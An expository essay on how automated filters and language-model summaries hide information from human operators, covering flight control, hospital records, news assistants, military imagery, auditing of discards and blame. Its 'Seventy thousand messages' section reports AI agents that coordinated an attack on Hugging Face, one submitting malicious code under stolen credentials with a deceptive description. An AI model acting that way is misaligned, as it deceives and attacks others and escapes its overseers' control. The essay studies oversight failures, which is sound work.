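Automating data gathering will probably improve normal work, as other kinds of automation do. It should often improve situation awareness too, because at Level 1 the first readings are out of date by the time the flight controller hears the last.

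Being passive should reduce situation awareness less on the Observe scale than when a computer makes the decisions, because someone who receives filtered data can still interpret it and decide what to do. People tend to remember and understand things better when they produce them themselves, which may be why choosing an action prepares them to take over.

From Level 5 upwards, however, she can lose awareness because some of the facts never reach her, an effect that these experiments barely tested. Whether her awareness rises or falls overall then depends on how many faults the filter criteria cover. The invented figures below illustrate this. They assume that highlighting and filtering help her notice the faults that the criteria cover, and that highlighting makes her somewhat less likely to notice the rest.

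| Display | Covered faults she notices | Other faults she notices | All faults she notices, if one in ten is not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, all readings plain | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Level 4, relevant readings highlighted | 97% | 25% | 90% |
| Level 5, relevant readings only | 99% | 0% | 89% |

If researchers asked her about all these faults and averaged the answers, her measured awareness would rise by 13 percentage points from Level 3 to Level 5, even though she would go from noticing four in ten of the uncovered faults to noticing none. If they asked only about readings that the display was designed to show, they would miss this loss. Experiments on filters therefore need to report awareness of what the filter shows separately from awareness of what it leaves out.

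On these figures, if every missed fault is equally serious, Level 5 outperforms Level 4 only when fewer than about 7% of faults fall outside the rule, and it outperforms Level 3 when fewer than about 32% do. If missing a fault outside the rule is ten times as serious as missing one the rule covers, Level 5 outperforms Level 3 only when the share outside the rule is below about 5%.

The dispute over the nuclear study matters here too. A filter is most harmful when it is working as designed, so an experiment would miss the main danger if it tested only a program crash or the failure of a valve that the filter displays. Researchers would have to introduce a fault that the filter criteria do not cover, such as the slow propellant leak, and check whether people at Levels 3, 4, 5 and 6 notice it. They would also need to keep the rest of the job the same, including who makes the decisions.

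### Are levels the right description?

Some critics think the evidence is inconsistent because levels are a poor way to describe automation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a line, because this implies that a designer must give up one to get more of the other. He proposes two separate scales, so that a system can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates much of the fine movement and gives the surgeon more precise control over an incision. Shneiderman also quotes a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, called levels of autonomy "attractive" but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

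Practitioners have had similar trouble using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA report on airlines that wrote policies around a simple hierarchy of levels. Several of the airlines later dropped the hierarchy because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations that can't be ranked in a single order. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling for oil and gas, where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes.

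Dekker and Woods criticized this way of dividing work in 2002, in the "abracadabra" paper that Parasuraman and his co-authors later answered. Jamieson and Skraaning take up the related complaint that levels restrict the questions designers ask. When they worked on ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to decide whether operators should deal with many small automated systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation.

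In 2018 Kaber opened a journal debate on the subject. According to EE World Online, he acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Sheridan, who had helped create the original ten-level scale, doubted that allocating functions between people and computers could ever become a science. He expected designers of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

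Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep and refine levels, because he thought designers find them useful and have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly is not very useful, and that waiting for a replacement discourages people from looking for one. Endsley also defended levels, as one important aspect of design. Her position is easier to support than a claim that the level alone determines how people will perform. The 2014 meta-analysis supports her position to some extent, since the degree of automation did predict performance during normal work.

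Both sides' arguments apply to the Observe scale. Its eight levels combine who gathers the data, what the operator sees and whether the computer ranks the data. Once the computer has gathered the data, a designer could combine display and ranking in six ways that still show the operator some data, but the scale has levels for only four.

| What the operator sees | Without ranking | With ranking |
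|---|---|---|
| All the data, plain | Level 3 | No level |
| All the data, relevant items highlighted | Level 4 | No level |
| Filtered data only | Level 5 | Level 6 |

The scale leaves out useful combinations. It presents ranking as a step beyond filtering, but a computer could, for example, sort all 200 readings by importance and leave every one on the screen.

Comparing two levels can also mix the effects of two changes. A Level 6 display differs from a Level 4 display in both filtering and ranking. If operators did worse at Level 6, an engineer would not know whether to restore the hidden data or remove the ranking. When van Tuijn and colleagues built naval interfaces at these two levels, the other three functions changed as well, so the experts' opinions could not isolate the effect of filtering or ranking.

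Shneiderman's second scale covers how much control the operator has over the filter, which NASA's levels leave out. But more control does not always help, and Shneiderman warns against giving people too much of it.

The strongest argument for keeping the Observe scale is that the operator's access to data changes at Levels 5 and 7. A project team can use those levels to ask what data will be missing and who might need it. But the level numbers are a poor measure of awareness. Awareness may well rise from Level 1 to Level 3, and it could rise again from Level 5 to Level 6 if ranking helps an overloaded operator find the important items in time.

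A team could describe its display more fully by stating who gathers the data, which data appear, whether the operator can retrieve the rest, how the computer ranks the data and who sets the filter criteria. For the flight controller, this might lead to a screen that lists all 200 readings, with the hot pump and the weak battery first, then the readings that changed most in the past hour. This screen has no number on NASA's scale, but it would show the falling tank pressure near the top while the pressure was still within limits.

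## What changes when the filter is learned, or rewrites what it selects?

The filters that Proud, Hart and Mrozinski had in mind in 2003 follow hand-written rules, such as "show the readings outside their limits", and pass on each selected item unchanged. Many newer filters learn their criteria from examples instead. Others use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to write a summary that the operator reads in place of the items.

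### Criteria that nobody wrote

To train a filter for the flight controller's 200 readings, engineers might collect ten years of data and mark the moments when something needed attention. The program gives each moment a score by multiplying the readings, and combinations of them, by a set of weights. It compares the scores with the engineers' marks, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many thousands of times.

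A filter like this might catch the slow propellant leak. If several tanks leaked during those ten years, it could learn to flag a steadily falling pressure even at 251 units, although no engineer thought to write that rule.

However, the controller can no longer read the criteria, which are now thousands or even billions of numbers. She would learn almost nothing from a printout of every weight, so in practice a learned filter is usually at A5 on the SESAR scale, even when nobody is hiding anything.

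Learned filters can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. Suppose one catches 95% of the kinds of fault it was trained on and 30% of other kinds. If 2% of faults are unfamiliar, it catches about 94% overall. On a new spacecraft where 40% are unfamiliar, it catches 69%, but a test on the old data would still give 95%. Written rules fail on unfamiliar faults too, as with the suppressed low-flow alarm, but an engineer can read a rule and work out which faults it will miss.

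Retraining can make this worse. Developers often update a filter using records of what people opened, but an analyst can open only the reports she is shown. A relevant report that the filter left out is therefore never recorded as relevant. If the developers count every unopened report as irrelevant, the filter also learns that leaving it out was correct.

### Sorting security alerts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch computer networks for attacks, adopted learned filters early because they receive so many false alarms. *That Escalated Quickly* (Gelman et al., 2023) describes a system trained to predict which alerts would need action. On real data, it suppressed 54% of the false alarms, kept 95.1% of the alerts that needed action and cut the response time to real incidents by 22.9%.

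An analyst would probably welcome that trade-off, even though about one in 20 important alerts falls below the threshold. But unlike leaking tanks, attackers can study what gets through and change their methods to look like harmless activity, so the 95.1% may not last.

Language models have a different role in these centres. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh et al., 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical data, such as unfamiliar commands, or to improve their writing, and kept the important decisions for themselves. That is encouraging, but it shows how analysts treat a tool they choose to consult, and is weak evidence about what they would notice if software had already ranked an alert near the bottom of the list.

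### From selecting to rewriting

At Level 5 the flight controller sees two of her 200 readings, exactly as the sensors reported them. If a language model writes her a status report instead, it can make three kinds of error.

| Error | Sentence in the report | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The pump is hot and the battery is weak." | Both faults, and a tank that is losing pressure |
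| Overstatement | "All other systems are stable." | The other readings are within limits, but one is falling |
| Invention | "The crew has restarted the pump." | No restart |

The overstatement may do more harm than the filter's omissions. A careful controller who sees only two readings might wonder whether the tank is all right. The sentence gives her a wrong answer and a reason not to look.

A summary also combines work that the NASA scale assigns to different levels and columns. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the single sentence that emergency physicians use to introduce a patient's history and complaint. The model first selected which hospital records to read, based on their titles and the patient's complaint. It selected an average of 3.7 out of seven types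 of record, then condensed them.

It therefore gathered and filtered information when it chose the records, and filtered again when it decided what to keep from them. It also ranked the facts by deciding which belonged in a single sentence, and interpreted them by connecting the patient's history to the new complaint. No single level on the Observe scale describes this arrangement. The ranking suggests Level 6, but a physician who reads only the sentence sees none of the raw data, as at Level 7, and the interpretation belongs in the Orient column.

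Errors can enter at each of these steps, and the physician sees only the final sentence. The model requested recordings of the heart's electrical activity for all eight patients who were short of breath. It requested no heart tests for the four with back pain, which Golchini and colleagues consider appropriate. That is usually right, but back pain is occasionally a sign of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. A physician could not tell from the final sentence whether the heart tests were normal or the model had never opened them.

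### Summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten language models made broader claims than the originals. They counted a claim as broader if the summary dropped a limit on who or how many a result applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

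One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts for which each of the six newer models introduced a broader claim.

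| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the study it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why. They also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for physicians, and found that the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models.

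These figures probably exaggerate how often a summary would mislead someone. Under the study's rules, changing "surgery was associated with" a lower rate of cancer to "surgery is associated with" it counts as an overgeneralisation, but few physicians would treat a patient differently because of the tense. Omitting the 26 weeks from the dulaglutide result is more serious, but the totals combine both kinds of change. Peters and Chin-Yee also tested the newer models in March 2025, so the percentages are for software that companies have since replaced. Most of the newer models they tested did worse than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume later versions have fixed the problem.

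### Summaries of medical records

Hospitals provide better evidence on omissions and a strong case for using summaries. The patients in the emergency study had an average of about 5,600 words of notes, and emergency physicians are interrupted 12 or 13 times an hour. 21 emergency physicians compared the sentences for 99 visits without knowing who had written which. On average, they rated GPT-4o's sentences 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy and the original physicians' 3.4. They also rated the model's sentences as more complete and more useful. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

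The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because the raters had only the notes available to the model and could not confirm anything the original physician had learned by talking to the patient.

A Dutch hospital got a more mixed result in April 2025 with longer documents. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which the AI had written. They found the AI's summaries about as correct and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's, and they rejected nine of the AI's outright.

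Omissions also seem more common than inventions in everyday use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians left 147 comments on summaries in their hospital's record system. Most were favourable, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented details. Inventions can still be dangerous. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate".

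A model can also get the facts right and invent the connection between them. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a summary of a simulated patient's record that attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening blood sugar. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well, and the blood test had not yet taken place. Someone who checked only the drug and the new dose would have found no error.

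Omissions are harder to count than invented facts, because people have to agree on what a summary should contain. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a program that searches for omissions. Two clinicians reviewed its ten most likely candidates for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25. But they agreed on only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them considered meaningful.

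Notes written by people are also far from complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 notes that clinicians had written for public research collections with transcripts of the consultations. By its strict standard, every note had at least one important discrepancy, and the two collections averaged about 11 and 7 per note. In the larger collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts.

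The same group examined 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the record. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

Companies often check such notes with a second language model. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of this check by giving the second model a complete note and a copy with one deliberate error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the model gave the faulty copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing in the note to check against the transcript. The checks improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the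 note, but the best method still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions.

The study is a preprint whose lead author works at a company, Composo, but its main finding agrees with earlier research outside medicine. That finding means a hospital could add an automatic check, see fewer reported errors and still miss most omissions.

### Answers about the news

When someone asks an AI assistant about the news, the assistant looks for articles, chooses among them and writes an answer. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test that the Union organised with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers.

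| Problem the journalists rated as significant | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context for a non-expert to understand | 14% |
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, and the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37% of theirs. The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly or depended on detail. Leaving aside problems with sources, 47% of the answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault. A reader who sees one number stated confidently cannot tell whether it is today's or last week's, but a list of dated articles would at least show that the number had been rising.

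The headline figure of 45% calls for some caution because the broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and are campaigning for changes to them, although the journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant produced them. Each question also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have affected the sources it chose. The 20% figure for inaccuracy is more useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether the facts are right.

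The assistants are also improving. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o during the second round and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its report in October 2025. But the assistants also refuse fewer questions, down from 3% in the first round to 0.5% in the second. This is a drawback when the answer they give is wrong, because a refusal would have sent the reader to look elsewhere.

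Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. If they rarely check its answers as a result, they are being complacent.

### Military intelligence

Military intelligence agencies use both kinds of automation because they collect far more images than their analysts can examine. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers find objects in drone footage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over much of the project in 2023. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines images with data from other sensors on a map and marks the objects its software detects.

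An analyst who opens one of these images is working at Level 4, with some objects marked and everything else visible. But analysts cannot open most of the images. If the software finds nothing in an image, probably nobody will look at it, so a vehicle the software missed is as well hidden as it would be at Level 5.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Snow changes the background and hides the outlines that a detector has learned, so snowy scenes are an example of inputs unfamiliar to a learned filter.

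Even if the software finds only 60% of the tanks, it may find far more than people would, because it can examine every image. If analysts had time for 5% of the images, chosen at random, and recognised 84% of the tanks in them, they would find about 4% of all the tanks. In practice analysts choose images better than at random, and the software's false alarms take up some of their time, but these two factors could hardly offset so large a difference.

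The gains in speed are also large. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. According to Bloomberg, one officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, which works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. If the software has already assembled the evidence, 45 seconds may be enough for the officer to confirm it, but leaves little time to consider what evidence is missing.

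The NGA has since gone further than marking images. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that the agency had begun circulating intelligence products that no person had worked on, with a standard label to identify them. The label warns readers to be careful but doesn't show whether the software overlooked a vehicle in the image, and readers who receive only the finished product have no image to check.

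In its papers on AI in armed conflict, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that faster and wider collection of information could help commanders follow the law and protect civilians. It also warns that the same systems could lead to wrong decisions, especially when people rely too much on the output or have too little time to question it.

Researchers have some evidence for that worry, though little of it comes from soldiers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a computer or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it. Those with the least experience tended to distrust it, and those with more experience were better balanced. A short introductory course might therefore make new users trust AI more without making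 them better at judging its advice.

Learned criteria are also hard to use in war. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's argument that AI depends on plentiful data and stable judgements, which war tends to destroy. An enemy who learns what the software recognises can also disguise vehicles or use civilian ones. Lindsay's claim is probably too sweeping, because some military tasks stay much the same. A radar for detecting incoming missiles, for example, has a narrow task and a few predictable signals to detect. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations*, contrasted such tasks with watching drone video for anything important, where nobody can list the targets in advance. His doubts about what AI could do are ten years old, and image recognition has improved greatly since, but the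 distinction still helps to identify where a filter's omissions are likely to be worst.

The published figures on Maven measure how fast people work and how well the software recognises objects. They do not show how often users notice a vehicle that the software failed to mark, or whether users know that it does badly in snow. Researchers could find out by pausing an exercise and questioning users, as they do with pilots and controllers. The armed forces may have done this and kept the results secret.

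### Seventy thousand messages

Some records are now so large that people can hardly read them without a machine's help. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on computer security tasks. In July 2026, the agents found a way to communicate and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

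That is an average of one every six seconds, day and night. At five seconds each, a person reading for eight hours a day would need 12 days to finish. Many would take longer than five seconds, because they were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the messages around them. The agents' own records of their work were even longer, often millions of words or word fragments for a single agent.

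The three investigators who examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which searched the records, picked out passages and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. This was too much for the investigators to read, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings.

The investigators checked what they could and found several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one of the attackers used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

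The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. They are less confident in their account than they would be for an incident simple enough to investigate themselves.

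## How can an operator stay aware of what was left out, and who answers for it?

METR's investigators could go back to the agents' original messages when a machine-written analysis looked wrong. Most operators have less time, and nothing on the screen shows them when something has been left out. Designers and employers can show operators more about the filter, give them practice at catching its mistakes, and check what it discards.

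### Showing the filter criteria

Operators may assume that nothing is wrong because the screen shows no alerts, even though the computer has not checked for the fault. Letting operators see the computer's criteria, and at A3 on the SESAR scale also change them, is meant to prevent this.

The FAA's design standard supports this in principle. It recommends giving users an adequate understanding of how an automated system works and teaching them when it is likely to be unreliable. It also warns that judging when to doubt the computer may add to their workload. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, explanations roughly halved the share of cases in which radiologists followed a wrong AI result. But those radiologists could see the result they needed to question. A flight controller who reads a heading such as "readings outside their limits" has to think of something that isn't on her screen,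 which is probably harder.

A learned filter has no short rule to display, but its designers could publish how well it performs in different conditions. An analyst using Maven would learn more from "accuracy below 30% in snow" than from the software's millions of weights. However, someone has to measure each condition separately, and the list can cover only conditions that someone thought to test.

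### A way back to the raw data

A button that opens the raw data lets an operator follow up a suspicion. The FAA's standard requires easy access to data that users need, but it lets designers leave out data that users don't need. An engineer who assumes that a leak always shows up as a pressure below its limit could decide that the controller doesn't need to see a reading of 251.

Operators can also open the right data and still miss the problem. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, a computer aid named the fault. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see their data. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. Six of them had not opened all the data they needed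 to check it. The other five had, but four of those five seemed to have looked at the data without properly taking it in.

Most of the students used the raw data. Even a group that had not yet seen the aid fail opened 92% of the relevant readings on average. But a red light came on each time there was a fault to investigate, and the researchers had warned the students to check the aid's diagnoses. Operators get no such prompt when a filter omits something. The Finnish control-room operators could call up their suppressed alarms, but they mostly stopped scrolling through lists when they got busy.

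The FAA also recommends making automated and non-automated information equally prominent, because this may reduce automation bias. Doing this for all information would defeat the purpose of a filter, but a designer could do it for the few readings most likely to contradict the computer, for example by keeping a small chart of the tank pressures on the screen. The chart would take up some space, but the controller would see it without needing a reason to open it.

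### Counting hidden items and testing the display

The message "198 readings hidden" reminds the controller that she is not seeing everything. It takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't show whether any of the hidden readings matter.

A simple count is also a poor way to detect a failing filter. If the hit rate of the intelligence analyst's filter fell from 95% to 50%, the number of reports hidden each day would rise by only four or five, from about 9,491. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 20. A breakdown would be more useful, such as "198 hidden, of which one has changed by more than 3% in the past hour". This would reveal the leak, but only because somebody had suspected that changes might matter and had, in effect, added a second filter with different criteria.

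A live test signal, unlike a static "program functioning" flag, could reveal a silent breakdown like the one in the 2003 blackout. But it covers only the kind of fault an engineer chose to simulate. An artificial tank pressure of 190 would appear on the controller's screen every time because it is below the limit of 200, while the real leak, at 251, stayed hidden.

### Searching by hand

Operators who always work from a filtered display may forget what the rest of the data normally look like. The FAA recommends occasional periods of manual control during long stretches of automation, to reduce complacency and maintain skills such as scanning instruments. It cites laboratory experiments in which people alternated between manual and automated control, for example every ten minutes, without performing worse. The equivalent for a filter is to switch it off for a while and search all the data.

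Whether such a search finds omissions depends mainly on how much there is to read. The flight controller can look at all 200 readings in under two minutes if each takes her half a second. If she does this once an hour, she has four chances to notice the falling pressure before it reaches its limit. If she has a 40% chance of noticing it each time and her searches are independent, she has an 87% chance of catching the leak early.

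The intelligence analyst can read only 60 of her 10,000 daily reports in half an hour. At that daily rate, she would come across a relevant report about once in 17 working days, and a relevant report that the filter would have left out about once in 333. Half an hour a day might keep her familiar with ordinary reports, but it is far too little time to find what the filter leaves out.

Operators can best search manually when little else is happening. The FAA advises designers to give operators the most automated help when their workload is highest and somewhat less when it is low. It also warns against changing the amount of automation unexpectedly, so operators should know beforehand when the filter will switch off.

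### Training with an aid that fails

Employers often warn people that a computer can make mistakes and tell them to check it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more from seeing the computer fail than from being warned. They used an earlier version of the same life-support simulation, in which the aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. Their results cover 23 engineering students.

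The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute main test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly but missed the tenth and the thirteenth.

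| Training | Missed the first fault that the aid missed | Missed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 80% | 22% |
| Warning and two missed faults | 18% | 18% |

The warning alone did very little to prepare students for the first failure. After that failure, both groups did about equally well, so the first group seems to have learned from it what the second had learned in training.

The benefit applied only to the kind of failure the students had experienced. For the fourteenth fault, the aid sounded its alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. A hospital that shows radiologists examples of false marks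 should therefore not expect them to become better at finding unmarked cancers.

Reichenbach and colleagues found that seeing an early failure had a similar benefit when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Whether the aid had worked correctly 5 or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference. In the longer sessions, the early failure still affected how thoroughly students checked after two hours.

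These results conflict less than they seem to with the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Practice with an aid that works teaches people to rely on it, and the experiments reduced errors without eliminating them. In its 2003 standard, the FAA also expected training to help less with omissions than with wrong advice. Bahner's later result gives some reason to be more hopeful about omissions, but the study had only about a dozen students in each group.

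This training takes simulator time and makes people work harder afterwards. During fault-free periods, the students who had experienced missed faults opened about 19 pieces of information a minute, while the other group opened about 14. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, because the students trained and took the test on the same day, and a working filter might go months without a serious omission. Trainers would probably need to repeat the exercise. They would also have to show operators afterwards what the filter had hidden, since operators seldom find out in ordinary work.

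### Auditing the discards

An organisation can also have an auditor read a random sample of the discarded items. If the sample contains n items, n is large, and none of them is relevant, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of relevant items among all discards is below about 3/n. This is because, if a share p of all discards is relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n.

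The next table applies this rule to three filters that would give the analyst almost the same screen, assuming each report takes 30 seconds to read.

| Hit rate | Relevant share of the discards | Clean sample needed to rule out that share | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 111 | 333 | Under 3 hours |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 95% | 1 in 19,000 | 57,000 | 475 hours |

An auditor could expose the worst filter in a few hours of reading. But to show that a filter loses fewer than one relevant report in 19,000 discards, the auditor would have to read more than 57,000 discards without finding a relevant one, which would take about 59 working days. A filter that loses exactly one in 19,000 would nearly always fail that test, because a sample that size would contain an average of three missed reports.

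A more realistic audit might cover 100 discards a day, which takes 50 minutes. If the auditor found no relevant reports among them in a month of 20 working days, the auditor could rule out only rates above about one relevant report in 670 discards. The filter might still be losing 14 relevant reports a day. Since it displays nine or ten, its hit rate could be as low as 40%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every relevant report. People miss rare items during long searches, and an auditor who recognises only 80% of relevant reports needs a sample of about 71,000. Random audits are therefore poor at detecting rare misses, but they are still worth doing to catch a filter that has gone badly wrong.

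### Sampling near the threshold and planting known cases

If the filter gives every report a score, the auditor can read the discards that scored just below the threshold. If the scores of relevant and irrelevant reports again follow normal curves of equal width, the 100 discards closest to the threshold each day contain a relevant report about once in 12 days, compared with about once in 190 days for 100 random discards. The 500 closest contain more than half of the relevant reports that the filter wrongly discards.

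This method finds only the reports that the filter nearly displayed. A new kind of threat may score close to zero because it resembles nothing in the training data. Written rules have the same weakness. The leaking tank's reading of 251 units is not close to its lower limit of 200, so an auditor who checked only readings near their limits would miss it. The auditor also can't estimate the overall miss rate without randomly sampling the lower scores too.

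The auditor can instead plant known cases. If the auditor adds 60 relevant reports to the day's messages and the filter displays all of them, the rule of 3/n gives a miss rate below 5% for reports of that kind. This takes 60 reports instead of tens of thousands because the auditor already knows they are all relevant.

Planted reports have to resemble real ones closely, and somebody has to remove them before anyone acts on them. Copies of the examples the filter learned from will make it look better than it is. Planted reports also test only the cases the auditor thought of. An engineer who had thought of slow leaks could plant a simulated one among the 200 readings and discover the gap in the rule within hours. If nobody had thought of them, only random samples or a search by hand could reveal the gap.

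### Who gets the blame

When a filter leaves out something important, those responsible might include the designer who set the criteria, the organisation that chose how much to automate and the operator who never saw the item. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

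One of her examples is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error". An Associated Press story on a later official report mentioned only near the end that control rooms were often badly designed. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking, which might have prevented the collision, was off while Uber's software was driving.

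Elish also argues that certification can make this outcome more likely. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a confused handover then causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Blame does not always fall on operators. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

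People might excuse an operator whose filter hides an item, since she is in much the same position as those technicians. They are less likely to excuse her if she had a button for the raw data, because an investigator can point out that the item was one click away. A warning to double-check the computer can have the same effect. All of Bahner's students had access to the raw data and a warning, and of those who were given nothing more, 80% missed the first fault that the aid missed. Such measures may do more to shift responsibility onto operators than to help them find what is missing.

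Elish's cases show that blame can fall unfairly, but not how often it does. She chose famous accidents, relied largely on news coverage, and wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The official investigation of Air France 447 also discussed training and how the aircraft's systems gave the crew feedback, while many news reports focused on the pilots.

### The case for holding operators accountable

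The FAA's standard keeps the user in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. US aviation rules likewise make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Elish finds it reasonable to hold people accountable, since holding a machine accountable does not serve justice in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

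Holding operators accountable for omissions also gives them a reason to ask what a filter leaves out and to object to a display they cannot check. Otherwise, they might accept whatever appeared on the screen. Operators sometimes have information that designers could not have had. In the 2003 blackout, for example, only the FirstEnergy operator who took the neighbouring utility's call could have acted on it at that moment.

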